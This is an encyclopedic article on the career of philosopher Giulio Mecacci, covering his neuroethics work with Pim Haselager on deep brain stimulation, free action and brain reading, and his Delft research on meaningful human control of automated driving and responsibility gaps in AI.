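# The career and research of Giulio Mecacci

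## Education and academic posts

Giulio Mecacci is a philosopher of mind and technology who works on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) and of devices that record or alter brain activity. He is an associate professor at Radboud University in Nijmegen, the Netherlands, where he belongs to the AI department and the Donders Institute for Brain, Cognition and Behaviour. He was first at Radboud until about the end of 2017, and wrote about brain technology there with Pim Haselager, a philosopher and psychologist. He then spent some years at Delft University of Technology, where he turned to self-driving vehicles and worked with the moral philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio. He had returned to Radboud by the spring of 2021. Human control of AI has remained his main subject since his time at Delft.

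On his profile page at 4TU.Ethics, the ethics centre of the Dutch technical universities, Giulio Mecacci gives his particular interest as "developing and operationalising the notion of Meaningful Human Control to address responsibility gaps". Operationalising a notion means turning it into something engineers can build and test.

### The main terms in his work

Suppose a woman is sitting in a car that is driving itself along a motorway. A lorry swerves, the software cannot cope and hands control back to her, and a second or two later the car hits someone. It would be unfair to condemn her for failing to do what hardly anyone could have done, even though she is the obvious person to blame. TU Delft's *Ensuring that humans don't become a machine's moral crumple zone* raises this case: Tesla may hold that the human driver is always responsible, but how quickly can anyone step in when a car on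 autopilot meets a sudden emergency? The title compares the driver, who absorbs the blame, to the front of a car, which crumples to absorb an impact. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024), in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, a chapter that Mecacci co-wrote, also warn that a driver may not have enough time to react when the automation gives up control.

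*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) lists the parties that may be involved in a single automated car. One company builds the car, another supplies its digital systems and a third the machine learning, while some of the data come from other people's driving. Public agencies set the standards, regulate the traffic and license the drivers. If the software also changes as it takes in new data, even its designers may be unable to predict what it will do, or to work out afterwards why it did it. Several of these people may have acted wrongly and helped to cause an avoidable crash, yet each may have a legitimate excuse because none of them could reasonably have foreseen it. This is a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and nobody can properly be held responsible.

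The term goes back to Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2004 that responsibility requires knowledge and control, and that machines that learn from their surroundings weaken both. Society must therefore either give up such machines or stop holding anyone responsible for what they do. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci share the worry but reject the idea that learning machines created the problem. In their view, bureaucracies and corporations have long caused harms that no single member could answer for, and AI adds new versions of this problem and makes it more visible. They think it matters practically as well as morally, because people who can count on escaping blame have less incentive to prevent harm, and victims are less likely to be compensated. They also think AI can erode four kinds of responsibility: blame, the duty to explain oneself to other people, the duty of public bodies to explain their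 decisions, and the forward-looking duty to promote shared goals and values, which for people who design or use AI includes preventing harm.

Philosophers do not all use the term "responsibility gap" in the same way. In the usual, strict sense, it means that nobody is responsible for a harm. Abbink and colleagues use a looser definition, on which it is "inherently difficult" to attribute responsibility to anyone. Only the looser definition covers a case where an engineer knew of the fault that caused a crash, but the proof lies in company files that nobody has opened. Somebody is responsible, but it is difficult to find out who. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the concept is defective as it stands and proposes replacing it with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" (epistemic means having to do with knowledge) and "control misalignments".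 The engineer's case shows why someone might want such a distinction.

Mecacci and his co-authors favour meaningful human control as the remedy, meaning control that keeps people morally responsible for what an autonomous system does even when nobody operates it directly. Abbink and colleagues trace the phrase to the early 2010s debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention once switched on. From 2013 the British campaign group Article 36 argued that international law should require meaningful human control over individual attacks. The word "meaningful" was important to the argument because a soldier who presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts it, with no real grasp of the situation, has control in name only. The same is largely true of a driver who grabs the wheel a second before impact.

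Many governments quickly took to the phrase because, unlike a ban, it allowed some autonomy in weapons, and it let negotiators avoid the old dispute over what "autonomy" means. Part of its appeal was therefore its vagueness, and Abbink and colleagues acknowledge that its precise meaning remains an open question.

Mecacci and his Delft colleagues write in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci et al., 2022) that people have meaningful control of an automated car if it behaves according to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and if any potentially dangerous event can be related to a human being. Neither condition requires a person to steer. More direct control is also not always better, since, as Abbink and colleagues observe, drunk driving would not be a problem for a car that drives itself.

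Neuroethics, the field in which Mecacci began publishing, is the study of the ethical questions that brain science and brain technology raise. If the driver in the same crash had been wearing a headset that measured her brain activity and warned her when she grew drowsy, her insurer might ask for the recording. Neuroethicists would ask whether the company is entitled to it, and whom a court should believe if the data suggest that her mind had wandered but she insists that she was watching the road. Similar headsets are already sold as controllers for computer games, and Mecacci and Haselager (2017), in *Identifying Criteria for the Evaluation of the Implications of Brain Reading*, point out that someone could use them to collect personal data without the wearer's knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on neuroethics includes Farah's 2010 explanation that the field needs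 its own name because neuroscience offers new ways to understand the mind "and to predict, influence, and even control it", and the resulting questions extend beyond medical ethics into philosophy of mind, psychology and law.

### Training and first period at Radboud

The title of Mecacci's Radboud University staff page, *Dr G. Mecacci (Giulio)*, indicates that he has a doctorate. Neither that page nor his 4TU.Ethics profile lists his degrees, thesis title or supervisors. His early affiliation with the Donders Institute does not establish where he earned his doctorate.

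One of Mecacci's early interests was deep brain stimulation, a treatment in which surgeons implant electrodes that deliver current to the brain. In 2014 he and Haselager published *Stimulating the self* in *AJOB Neuroscience*, on how conceptual frameworks influence people's reactions to the treatment. The journal invited a response, *Adverse Psychological Effects to Deep Brain Stimulation* (Moratti and Patterson, 2014). Mecacci and Haselager were therefore working together at least three years before the paper on brain reading, though Mecacci may not yet have had a post in Nijmegen.

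Haselager was well suited to collaborate on this kind of work. According to Radboud University's *Prof. W.F.G. Haselager (Pim)*, he took master's degrees in philosophy and psychology and received his PhD from the Free University of Amsterdam in 1995. He is now professor of the societal implications of AI at Radboud. On an older Radboud page, he lists robotics, deep brain stimulation and brain–computer interfaces (systems that let brain signals control a device) among the technologies he studies, and says he is particularly interested in using experiments and computer models in this work.

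The Donders Institute, where both men have their research base, includes philosophers, researchers who measure brains and others who study how children acquire speech. Donders Magazine (2025), the institute's own publication, reports that its researcher Paula Fikkert received a large European grant to study how sound, script and knowledge of language are related.

Firm evidence that Mecacci himself worked at the institute dates from December 2017. The brain-reading paper came out on 15 December and listed the Donders Institute as both authors' affiliation. Three days later, the university's press release, *Is it acceptable to use a brain scan to read a person's mind?* (Radboud University, 2017), introduced the pair as "of Radboud University" and quoted each of them. Mecacci had therefore already worked in Nijmegen when he came there after his years at Delft.

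### TU Delft

About five weeks later, *Meaningful Human Control over Automated Driving Systems* (Calvert, Heikoop et al., 2018) listed Mecacci as a member of TU Delft's Faculty of Technology, Policy and Management. It was an abstract for a conference on responsible innovation that the Dutch Research Council (NWO) held in Utrecht on 18 and 19 January 2018.

He moved around the end of 2017, but the two dates establish only the order of the posts. Authors often give the address of the place where they did the research, even if they have moved by the time the journal publishes it. Delft's driving project, which brought together philosophers, engineers and psychologists, had begun in 2017, so he may well have started there some months before the brain-reading paper appeared.

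By 2019, Delft listed Mecacci in its section for ethics and philosophy of technology, along with his co-author Santoni de Sio, in the university's entry for their paper *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (2019). The Delft records do not include Mecacci's rank.

Santoni de Sio came to technology from moral and legal philosophy. Eindhoven University of Technology's *Filippo Santoni de Sio* lists a philosophy degree in 2002 and a PhD in 2008, both from the University of Turin. While in Italy he published two books and many papers, all in Italian and none about technology. He joined TU Delft as a postdoctoral researcher in 2012, rose to associate professor, and left in 2024. He is now professor of ethics of technology at Eindhoven. His legal background shows in his later work with Mecacci on responsibility gaps, which starts from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's distinctions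 between senses of the word "responsibility".

Filippo Santoni de Sio's older TU Delft staff page, *Dr. Filippo Santoni de Sio*, describes him as co-director of the NWO-funded driving project from 2017 to 2020, while Santoni de Sio and colleagues date the whole project from 2017 to 2021. From June 2019 into 2020, he was also rapporteur for a group of experts who advised the European Commission on the ethics of driverless vehicles.

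### Return to Radboud

Mecacci returned to Nijmegen before the project's results were all published. The article on four responsibility gaps, published on 14 May 2021, lists Santoni de Sio at Delft and Mecacci at Radboud, in the Department of Cognitive Artificial Intelligence and the Donders Institute. The two submitted it on 26 May 2020, and the journal accepted it on 25 March 2021. Authors can update their addresses during revision, so he may have moved after the submission. He returned sometime between the 2019 article and the spring of 2021.

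TU Delft's record for the 2022 article on automated driving lists Mecacci under both Delft and Radboud. The article draws together the results of the Delft project, so the Delft affiliation may only credit the university where he had done the work. He may also have held posts at both universities for a time. The record is weak evidence that he was still based at Delft in 2022, because Radboud was his only published affiliation in 2021.

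The *Research Handbook on Meaningful Human Control of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Edward Elgar, July 2024), which Mecacci edited with Santoni de Sio and four others, gives his title as Assistant Professor of Ethics and Philosophy of AI at the Donders Institute. By 2026, Radboud University's staff pages listed him as associate professor. He holds that rank in the AI department, at the Donders Institute and at the Donders Centre for Cognition, and he teaches AI ethics and neurophilosophy. 4TU.Ethics lists him as both an affiliate member and an alumnus.

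## Work with Pim Haselager on free action and brain reading

Mecacci's three early papers with Haselager discuss patients with electrodes in their brains, volunteers who move a finger while a machine records their brain activity, and people whose thoughts might one day be read with a brain scanner. The focus shifts over the three papers from how patients see themselves to what others may do with a recording of someone's brain.

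### Deep brain stimulation and the self

In deep brain stimulation, a stimulator in the patient's chest supplies the current, and a remote control switches the device on and off and adjusts its settings. *Losing Meaning*, a 2021 article on such interventions, lists Parkinson's disease, movement disorders and epilepsy among the technique's uses, along with experimental treatment of obsessive–compulsive disorder, anorexia and depression. Some patients have said afterwards that they felt alienated, more impulsive or "like a robot". How common these changes are, and whether the stimulation causes them, is still debated.

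A man with Parkinson's disease may stop trembling after the operation but complain that he no longer feels like himself. The current may have changed his mood directly, but *Stimulating the Self* (2014) suggests that some such patients are reacting to a new idea of what they are. Mecacci and Haselager thought that people tend to picture themselves as minds distinct from their bodies, either because their culture teaches them to or because human cognition works that way. A patient who learns that a current in his brain can change how he feels may struggle to keep that picture. According to Moratti and Patterson's summary, he replaces it with a materialist picture centred on the brain, which doctors tend to pass on to their patients, and the change itself unsettles him.

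Mecacci and Haselager recommended replacing this picture with the embodied, embedded and enactive view, in which a mind depends on the whole body and its interaction with its surroundings as well as on the brain. They thought that a patient who saw himself this way need no longer feel threatened by the treatment.

In *Stimulating Good Practice*, a reply in the same issue of the journal, De Haan, Rietveld and Denys (2014) doubted that the claim applied to many patients. They observed that it concerns only reactions to the treatment, not effects of the current itself, and only those reactions that come from a brain-centred view of oneself. Their hospital in Amsterdam had given the treatment to 45 people with obsessive–compulsive disorder, and they had interviewed 18 of them in depth. Only one of the 18 held an explicitly brain-centred view, and it made him welcome the treatment. He thought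 he had a brain disorder and that repairing the brain was therefore the right thing to do. He was not afraid of losing his self, because he considered selves to be inventions. Nobody in the group had difficulty accepting the device, and one woman compared it to a new hip.

Moratti and Patterson blamed the invasiveness of the treatment instead. They predicted that depressed patients who recover on medication would be content, even if recovering that way forced them to think of their suffering as biological. They also suggested that people may be wary of electrodes because of the scandals of the 1960s and 1970s over electroshock and brain surgery on institutionalised patients. They questioned the remedy too, arguing that if people naturally think of themselves as disembodied minds, talking to the doctor differently will hardly change that. In another reply, Roy Dings and Leon de Bruin objected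 to the underlying idea of the self. Mecacci and Haselager had interpreted "I don't feel like myself anymore" as a failure to recognise the person one remembers being, but patients may give very different answers when asked what has changed.

The interviews are strong evidence against the idea that this kind of distress is common, but eighteen interviews could easily miss a rare reaction. People who have the operation for obsessive–compulsive disorder also want it to change how they think and feel, whereas people with Parkinson's disease mostly want to move properly again and may be less prepared for a change of mood. Even among Parkinson's patients, though, the device itself seldom causes trouble. De Haan and colleagues cite a 2006 study in which only 3 of 29 had difficulty accepting it. One interviewee in *Parkinson’s Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life* called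 himself a cyborg without feeling lost or alienated, and was surprised when his doctor insisted that he was a person. Either side could cite his case. He had a rather mechanical view of himself and it did him no harm, but he also counted the device as part of himself, which is close to the view that Mecacci and Haselager recommended.

### Free action and Libet's experiment

In the early 1980s the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet asked volunteers to flex a finger or wrist whenever they felt like it while watching a clock, and to report afterwards where the clock hand was when they first felt the intention to move. Scalp electrodes recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity that comes before voluntary movement. Verbaarschot, Haselager and Farquhar (2016) report in *Detecting traces of consciousness in the process of intending to act* that the build-up began about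 550 milliseconds before the movement and the felt intention about 200 milliseconds before it. The brain had therefore been preparing for some 350 milliseconds before the volunteer was aware of intending anything. Some researchers have concluded that conscious intentions play no part in causing actions.

Mecacci and Haselager's *A Reason To Be Free* (2015) questions whether the volunteers' movements were the right thing to study. A volunteer had no reason to flex a finger now rather than three seconds later, and it made no difference which he did, so Mecacci and Haselager classed such movements as arbitrary actions or guesses. They thought that free action requires reasons to act responsibly. Experimenters had treated the movements as model free actions because nothing but the self seemed to prompt them, which Mecacci and Haselager thought wrongly assumes that a conscious self must be free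 of every constraint to be free at all. A driver who brakes for a child has an excellent reason that comes from outside her, and on their account this makes her braking a better example of free action than the finger movement. If they are right, we can learn little about free will from Libet's 350 milliseconds. The paper cites Fischer and Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998), whose theory of control became central to Mecacci's work at Delft.

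Haselager and two colleagues, including Verbaarschot, then tried to build the idea into an experiment. They compared Libet's clock with a method in which a beep sounds at a random moment and anyone already intending to move must cancel the movement. In the original beep task, the movements served no purpose. Citing a manuscript by Mecacci and Haselager, the team had their 12 participants look at landscape photographs and press a button whenever they wanted the next one, with the clock still present in the clock task. This gave participants a reason to press, if only boredom, and made the press have a visible effect.

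When participants used the clock, they placed their intention an average of 0.15 seconds before the press, long after the readiness potential had begun. With the beeps, the average was 2.17 seconds before the press. In the slide task the readiness potential began only about 1.5 seconds before the press, so on average the intention came first, the reverse of Libet's order. Verbaarschot and colleagues concluded that an intention develops in stages, and that a prompt can reveal it before the person would report it unprompted.

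This does not show that having a reason made the difference. The two tasks also measured intention in different ways, and the inventors of the beep method had already found intentions up to 1.42 seconds before the movement without using slides. Participants had to empty their thoughts and act as spontaneously as possible, which worked against acting for a reason. In any case, boredom with a landscape is very different from a reason to act responsibly.

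Ordinary people do not seem to share Mecacci and Haselager's idea of freedom. In *Responsibility Without Freedom?* (2019), Vierkant, Deutschländer and colleagues asked 133 people to read short stories about a man called Matthias and rate him from 0 to 100, one group for how free he was and another for how responsible. In the story closest to Libet's experiment, Matthias needs to write an unimportant note and takes one of two identical pens without thinking. He scored 72 for freedom and 77 for responsibility. When he pondered the identical pens first, he scored 68 for freedom and 92 for responsibility. Across all the stories, deliberation made him seem less free and more responsible. Vierkant and colleagues inferred that Libet-style actions count as free by everyday standards, and that the objection that such actions lack reasons applies only to responsibility.

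The 2015 condition therefore fails as a description of what people mean by "free". Mecacci and Haselager could reply that they were proposing what experimenters ought to measure, as their subtitle, *Operationalizing 'Free Action'*, suggests. Their condition does better as an account of responsibility, but the respondents still held Matthias largely responsible for grabbing a pen without thinking. They treated deliberation as increasing responsibility, but not as necessary for it.

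### Five criteria for brain reading

Brain reading, the subject of the 2017 paper, is the attempt to infer a person's mental states from measurements of the brain alone. Researchers usually start with a volunteer whose mental state they know or think they know, perhaps because they have just shown her a picture of a house. They record her brain activity, repeat this many times, and train an algorithm to match patterns of activity to mental states. They can then use the algorithm to guess her state from a new recording. A headset for playing computer games uses similar equipment, but it only needs a signal that the player can produce on demand, whatever she is thinking at the time.

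Mecacci and Haselager drew on the philosopher A. J. Ayer's account of the ways minds are private. One of them is that a person normally has the last word on her own thoughts and feelings. Brain reading could change this, because some people may treat a brain measurement as a good reason to overrule her. For example, an insurer might trust data from a driver's brain-reading headset over what the driver says.

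Mecacci and Haselager proposed five criteria to help ethicists and policymakers judge how realistic such uses are. The criteria are listed below, with a headset that detects drowsy drivers as an example.

| Criterion | What it measures | A question about the headset |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The percentage of times the method identifies a mental state correctly | How often is the driver really drowsy when the alarm sounds, and awake when it does not? |
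| Reliability | How far the results stay the same over time and across people | Does it still work next month, or on her brother? |
| Informativity | How relevant the information is to the purpose at hand | Does her drowsiness settle whether she saw the lorry? |
| Concealability | How far someone could use the method without the person's knowledge | Could the maker analyse her recordings without her finding out? |
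| Enforceability | How far someone could use the method against the person's will | Could a court make her wear it and get a usable result? |

Huth and colleagues had mapped how the brain represents the meaning of speech, and thought that researchers might eventually decode inner speech. Their map had 12 semantic domains, such as "person", "visual" and "time". With it, a researcher might be able to tell that someone in the scanner was thinking about a person, but not which person. Even if the method were accurate, it would therefore yield little usable information, and far too little for a police interrogation. It would also be hard to use secretly, since people notice when they are put in a brain scanner.

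The paper's main example, a study by Ponseti and colleagues, is harder to judge. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain, to identify people with paedophilia. They showed subjects pictures of potential sexual partners of different sexes and ages and looked for signs of arousal. The method classified 95% of the subjects correctly; it missed some paedophiles but had no false positives. The scan detects arousal in general, and the researchers infer the preference from the picture that provoked it. The method worked well across subjects, but Mecacci and Haselager knew of no test of whether the same person would get the same result on another day. Haselager explained in the university's press release, *Is it acceptable to use a brain scan*, that he and Mecacci chose this case because they suspected that public acceptance of brain reading would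 be highest for it.

Mecacci and Haselager thought that therapists could use such a method to monitor their patients' progress, but doubted that a criminal court would accept it. American courts have refused evidence from an older technique of comparable accuracy, which measures arousal from changes in the penis. A court would also worry about false positives, which could lead it to convict an innocent person. Finding none in one experiment is encouraging but does not guarantee that there would be none among the many people the police might want to test. Above all, Ponseti's subjects had admitted their preference and cooperated fully, whereas a court would most want to test people who deny it.

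Such people could do a lot to spoil the scan. Moving a muscle adds noise, and enough noise makes the recording useless, although the operator will usually notice. Subtler resistance is harder to detect. A subject can perform the task badly or only some of the time, or let his mind wander. Even a shift of attention changes how his brain represents what he sees. Decoding works best when a person concentrates on a single task, and gets harder when he does several things at once or something other than what the researchers asked.

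Researchers face the same problem when they develop a method. For many mental states, they can find out what a volunteer is thinking only by asking her, so a volunteer who lies corrupts the algorithm's training data. Mecacci and Haselager imagined that some people might do this as a form of political activism. Nobody has solved the problem since. Jain (2026), in *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG*, studied silent reading partly because researchers cannot verify that participants in inner speech experiments are following instructions.

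Resisting is less effective against scans of the brain's anatomy, which researchers have used to look for lasting traits such as intelligence or self-control. Thinking about something else during the scan does not change the amount of white matter in a person's brain.

### How the estimate has held up

Mecacci and Haselager meant to cover the technology as of 2018 and the following five to ten years, so a result from 2026 is a fair test. In *Noninvasive decoding of typed sentences from human brain activity*, Levy, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the brain activity of 35 healthy volunteers while they typed sentences they had briefly memorised. Using recordings of the brain's magnetic fields, taken from outside the skull, a model reconstructed the sentences with an average character error rate of 29%. For the best participant, the rate was 18%, and the model got some sentences that were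 not in its training data exactly right. With electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp, the average rate was 65%.

This makes the 2017 assessment of informativity out of date. The language research that Mecacci and Haselager discussed could not distinguish one car from another, but a decoder can now recover whole sentences from some people. Reliability is still a problem, as they expected, since the weakest participant's error rate was 47%. Brain reading has not become much easier to conceal either, because the method that works needs a large magnetic scanner, while EEG, which fits into a headset, got most of the characters wrong.

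The study does not make enforcement look any easier, because the model decoded sentences that the volunteers were typing, and a person who refuses to type gives it nothing to decode. Experiments that decoded language from fMRI, without any typing, also depended on cooperation. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct mental images from brain activity, notes that such decoding failed when the participant resisted or when researchers had trained the decoder on other people. Until now, a decoder has needed hours of data from the person whose brain it reads, so in practice that person had to agree. Newer methods for decoding what people see need less data, so this safeguard may weaken. Mecacci and Haselager had already expected future technology to cope better with disruption, but declined to say when.

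### The dispute over mental privacy

The five criteria help to establish what someone could do with a brain-reading method, but not whether doing it would violate a right. The Danish philosopher Jesper Ryberg had questioned whether it would a year before the 2017 paper appeared. Ryberg (2016), in *Neuroscience, Mind Reading and Mental Privacy*, starts from the fact that people read one another's minds all day. If a man watches a colleague eat a biscuit and then hears her deny it, he knows she is lying, and he has not wronged her by knowing it. Anyone who thinks an involuntary brain scan violates a moral right to mental privacy must therefore explain what makes the scan different.

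Ryberg does not think that the scan gives more direct access to the mind, because it too relies on inference, through a series of technical and theoretical steps. The scan is not always more reliable either. Lie detection by fMRI makes mistakes, while the man who saw the biscuit disappear has good grounds for his conclusion. Control looks like a more promising difference, since people can control their facial expressions but not their neural activity. Yet they cannot stop themselves blushing, and they can ruin a scan by moving their tongue. The last possible difference is the amount of information, but Ryberg thinks that any limit would be arbitrary, since there is no clear reason why two and a half minutes of mind reading should violate a right if two minutes do not.

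The argument about amounts is the least convincing. Watching a neighbour through a window for a month is wrong even though a glance is not, and nobody can name the minute at which it becomes wrong. Ryberg also says little about secret scanning, in which a person cannot spoil the scan because she does not know about it. He points out that a bus passenger who does not know she is being watched also has little control, but she knows that she is in public and that other people can see her face, so she can at least take precautions. Mecacci and Haselager were right to make concealability a separate criterion.

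Ryberg concludes only that if forced brain scans are wrong, the reason is not that they violate a right to mental privacy. He does not claim that the scans are acceptable, and they might, for instance, violate a right to physical integrity. Mecacci and Haselager did not settle the question of rights. They cited the argument that checking witnesses' testimony with neurotechnology could serve the common good, and the opposing argument that it might infringe American constitutional protections against unreasonable searches and self-incrimination. The opposing argument came from Pardo and Patterson, and Patterson had replied to Mecacci and Haselager in 2014.

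The comparison with other kinds of mind reading can also support wider protection. In *Neuroethics* in 2024, Brown, of the University of Wollongong, argued that other methods, especially digital systems that combine several kinds of data, threaten privacy in much the same way as neurotechnology. Brown concluded that protection should extend beyond devices aimed at the brain. For example, software that logs how someone types on a phone can pick up early signs of Parkinson's disease without measuring the brain. López-Silva, Wajnerman-Paz and Molnar-Gabor criticise the sceptics in *Neurotechnological Applications and the Protection of Mental Privacy* (2024), but they too suggest that protecting people from the misuse of brain data may not require new strategies, even if such data are unique.

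The five criteria would suit this wider task, because their definitions have little to do with neuroscience apart from the word "brain". A phone would score far higher than a scanner on concealability, because its owner carries it everywhere and rarely knows what it records.

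## Work at TU Delft on human control of automated driving

Mecacci had argued in his 2015 paper that free action requires reasons. At Delft he asked how a machine could respond to people's reasons, as part of the NWO-funded project *Meaningful Human Control over Automated Driving Systems*. The team consisted of two philosophers, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci; two traffic engineers, Simeon Calvert and Bart van Arem; and two psychologists, Daniel Heikoop and Marjan Hagenzieker.

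TU Delft announced three use cases, each of which makes control difficult in a different way. Dual-mode cars, which a person can either drive or leave to the software, would share the road with ordinary traffic, and their drivers may have stopped paying attention. Pods are driverless vehicles that a supervisor may watch from a distance, and they may carry nobody who can drive. In truck platooning, lorries follow one another closely in an automated convoy, and a lorry may have to brake before its driver can react.

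Mecacci worked with the engineers and psychologists as well as Santoni de Sio. TU Delft's *Dissemination*, a list of the project's output up to 2020, names him as an author of five of the seven publications under "journal articles". He also presented the work to the Dutch vehicle authority and, with Calvert and Heikoop, at an event on driving skills.

### From guidance control to tracking and tracing

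The project took its theory from *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, another Delft philosopher. Mecacci had commented on a draft of the paper. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven drew on the debate on free will to give "meaningful human control" a precise meaning.

They started from what John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza call guidance control. Fischer and Ravizza think people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have ordinary causes, such as their brains or upbringing. A person has guidance control if the process by which she decides responds to reasons and is her own. The process responds to reasons if, in a good range of situations, a strong reason to act differently would lead her to do so. It is her own if she understands that her choices affect the world and that other people may react to her morally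 because of them.

A person has guidance control when their way of deciding responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with agoraphobia may see a man collapse in the street and know that she should help, but be unable to leave the house. She lacks guidance control because her way of deciding does not respond to that reason. A brainwashed man may respond to reasons, but his way of deciding is not his own. A man who tosses a coin over an important decision cannot blame the coin, because he chose to rely on it. People who leave decisions to software have also chosen a way of deciding, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied both requirements to people and machines together.

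Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call responsiveness to reasons "tracking", a term from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who thought that a belief counts as knowledge only if it would change with the facts. They give the example of software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It made no mistakes, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. An automated car therefore needs more than a good record. It must respond to the right features of the road, and to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, in the situations it is likely to meet. Engineers can also make those situations easier, for instance by giving automated cars a lane without cyclists or pedestrians.

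The tracing condition developed from the idea of ownership. A drunk driver may be incapable of controlling his car when he crashes, but he is still responsible because he chose to drink. With an automated car, someone else, such as an engineer or a manager, may have made the earlier choice. Tracing requires at least one person involved in the design or use of the system to understand both what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for it. The condition is not met if the manufacturer knows the car's limits but leaves responsibility to a driver who accepts it and overestimates the car.

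Neither condition guarantees good behaviour. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that an autonomous weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack. They consider the weapon to be under meaningful human control and the commander to be culpable.

### The scale of reasons

To design for tracking, an engineer must first know which reasons count, and whose. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio addressed this problem in their 2019 paper on dual-mode vehicles. The psychologist John Michon had divided driving into three levels, which were planning a trip, manoeuvring and operating the controls. If responding to reasons at any one of these levels is enough for control, then a passenger who only names a destination controls the car, and so does the software that steers it, even though software cannot bear responsibility.

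Mecacci and Santoni de Sio kept the idea of levels but extended it beyond the driver. Philosophers of action had long observed that one action can have many explanations. A driver may steer right to leave the motorway, to get home, to go to bed early and, ultimately, to do well at work. The proximity scale orders such reasons by how closely they influence what the car does. Simple intentions to steer or brake are at the near end, plans are further along, and the norms and values of a society are at the far end. Drivers typically hold the near reasons, while lawmakers express more distant ones through regulations. Only the order of the reasons matters, so an operator's intention for a Mars rover to avoid a crater is still the nearest reason even if the rover responds some 14 minutes late.

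In their example, Lucy is driving home in thick fog with the autopilot off, and a wrecked car is blocking her lane. Her immediate intention is to keep going straight, because she cannot see the wreck, but her plan is to get home safely. The car responds to the plan by cutting the engine and swerving around the wreck. Lucy's hands are on the wheel throughout, but in an ordinary car she would have driven into the wreck, so having a hand on the wheel is not enough for meaningful control.

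Her neighbour John comes by later, listening to jazz with the autopilot on. His car steers around the wreck as he would have wanted, without his touching anything, so a hand on the wheel is not necessary for control either. The car then starts to pull over so that he can help the victims. John would rather go home, so he grabs the wheel and accelerates, but the controls go dead and a voice tells him to put on his safety vest. The car is now following a legal duty to rescue, which lies further along the scale than his plans.

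Both cars respond to the nearest reason that does not conflict with a more distant one. This is a poor rule for a real car. If a child ran into the road and the driver swerved across a solid white line, a car that applied the rule literally would prevent the swerve because it conflicts with traffic law, even though saving a life matters more than the line. The scale measures how closely reasons influence the car, not how important they are. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer the rule only as an illustration and leave the choice of reasons to public debate, but an engineer would need that choice before building such a car.

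The scale works better for finding out what went wrong. In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a lorry crossing its path, and the crash killed the driver. The car responded to his nearest intentions, since it would have slowed if he had braked in time. But he wanted both to leave the driving to the car and to arrive safely, and the car could not detect that these reasons had come into conflict. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest that the car could have slowed and stopped in the emergency lane when he ignored its warnings. This would require better automation, which would put the car under more human control.

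They also considered the objection that a car would have to understand reasons, which may be beyond any machine in the near future. They answered that the system includes people, roads and rules as well as the car. A human operator can do some of the responding to reasons, and designers can build some of it in beforehand.

### Scoring the tracing condition

For tracing, Calvert, Mecacci and the rest of the team devised an "evaluation cascade". Assessors score each person involved on four aspects, using a six-point scale with 5 at the top. For each aspect they take the highest human score, compare it with the result from the row above, and keep the lower of the two. The result can therefore never rise from one row to the next. Santoni de Sio and colleagues report these results for a dual-mode car:

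| Aspect | Result after this row |
|---|---|
| Someone exerts operational control | 5 |
| A human being is involved | 4 |
| That person can understand and use the system | 2 |
| That person understands their moral responsibility for it | 2 |

The car's final score is 2 out of 5. Assessors could easily tell who was operating it, but they were much less confident that anyone understood how it would behave in practice. The scores are subjective, but they are consistent with a discussion the team held with 11 Dutch driving examiners. The examiners said that nobody was, or felt, responsible for ensuring that buyers understood their cars' assistance functions. They also thought that manufacturers should not make monitoring the software one of the driver's main tasks, because it demands extensive training and not everyone is suited to it.

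The table has a flaw, at least as Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe it. Suppose an engineer scores 5 for understanding the car and 1 for accepting responsibility, while the driver scores 1 and 5. The assessor takes the highest score in each row, finds two fives, and passes the car. But tracing should rule out cases like this, where nobody has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility. The assessor would get the correct result of 1 by taking each person's lower score first, and then the highest of those.

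### Four responsibility gaps

In their 2021 paper, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci extend the approach from cars to AI in general. They identify four kinds of responsibility at risk: culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. They propose meaningful human control as a remedy for gaps in all four. The Delft project funded the paper, although Mecacci was already back at Radboud.

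Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss culpability, or blame, using the fatal crash of an Uber test car in Arizona, which hit a pedestrian while driving in automated mode with an operator on board. The authorities pursued the operator, who could have intervened. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use the scale of reasons to look beyond the operator to Uber, which had chosen to test features on public roads before they were safe, and to Arizona, which had allowed this because it wanted to attract technology companies. In their view, both seem to deserve some of the blame. To prevent gaps in culpability, they propose ensuring that the people given each task have the skill and motivation to do it, so that the operator is not made a scapegoat while the company escapes blame.

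A moral accountability gap arises if a doctor who relies on AI for a diagnosis cannot tell her patient how the AI reached it. The proposed remedy is for her to keep the ability and motivation to understand the system and explain her decision. This is difficult, because even the designers of such systems often cannot say exactly how the systems distinguish the sick from the healthy. A more realistic aim would be for the doctor to explain why she trusted the system in this case and when she would not.

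Public accountability suffered when some American states used private companies' software to allocate welfare benefits. When the software made mistakes, the companies could not or would not explain them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want civil servants themselves to understand such systems well enough to answer for them.

An active responsibility gap arises before anything has gone wrong. A manager at an IT company may believe that her product benefits the public and that protecting people's privacy is not her job. Soldiers with a new AI weapon may know the law but lack the training to follow it, or the strength to resist pressure from their superiors. The remedy is training, incentives and a professional culture like aviation's safety culture.

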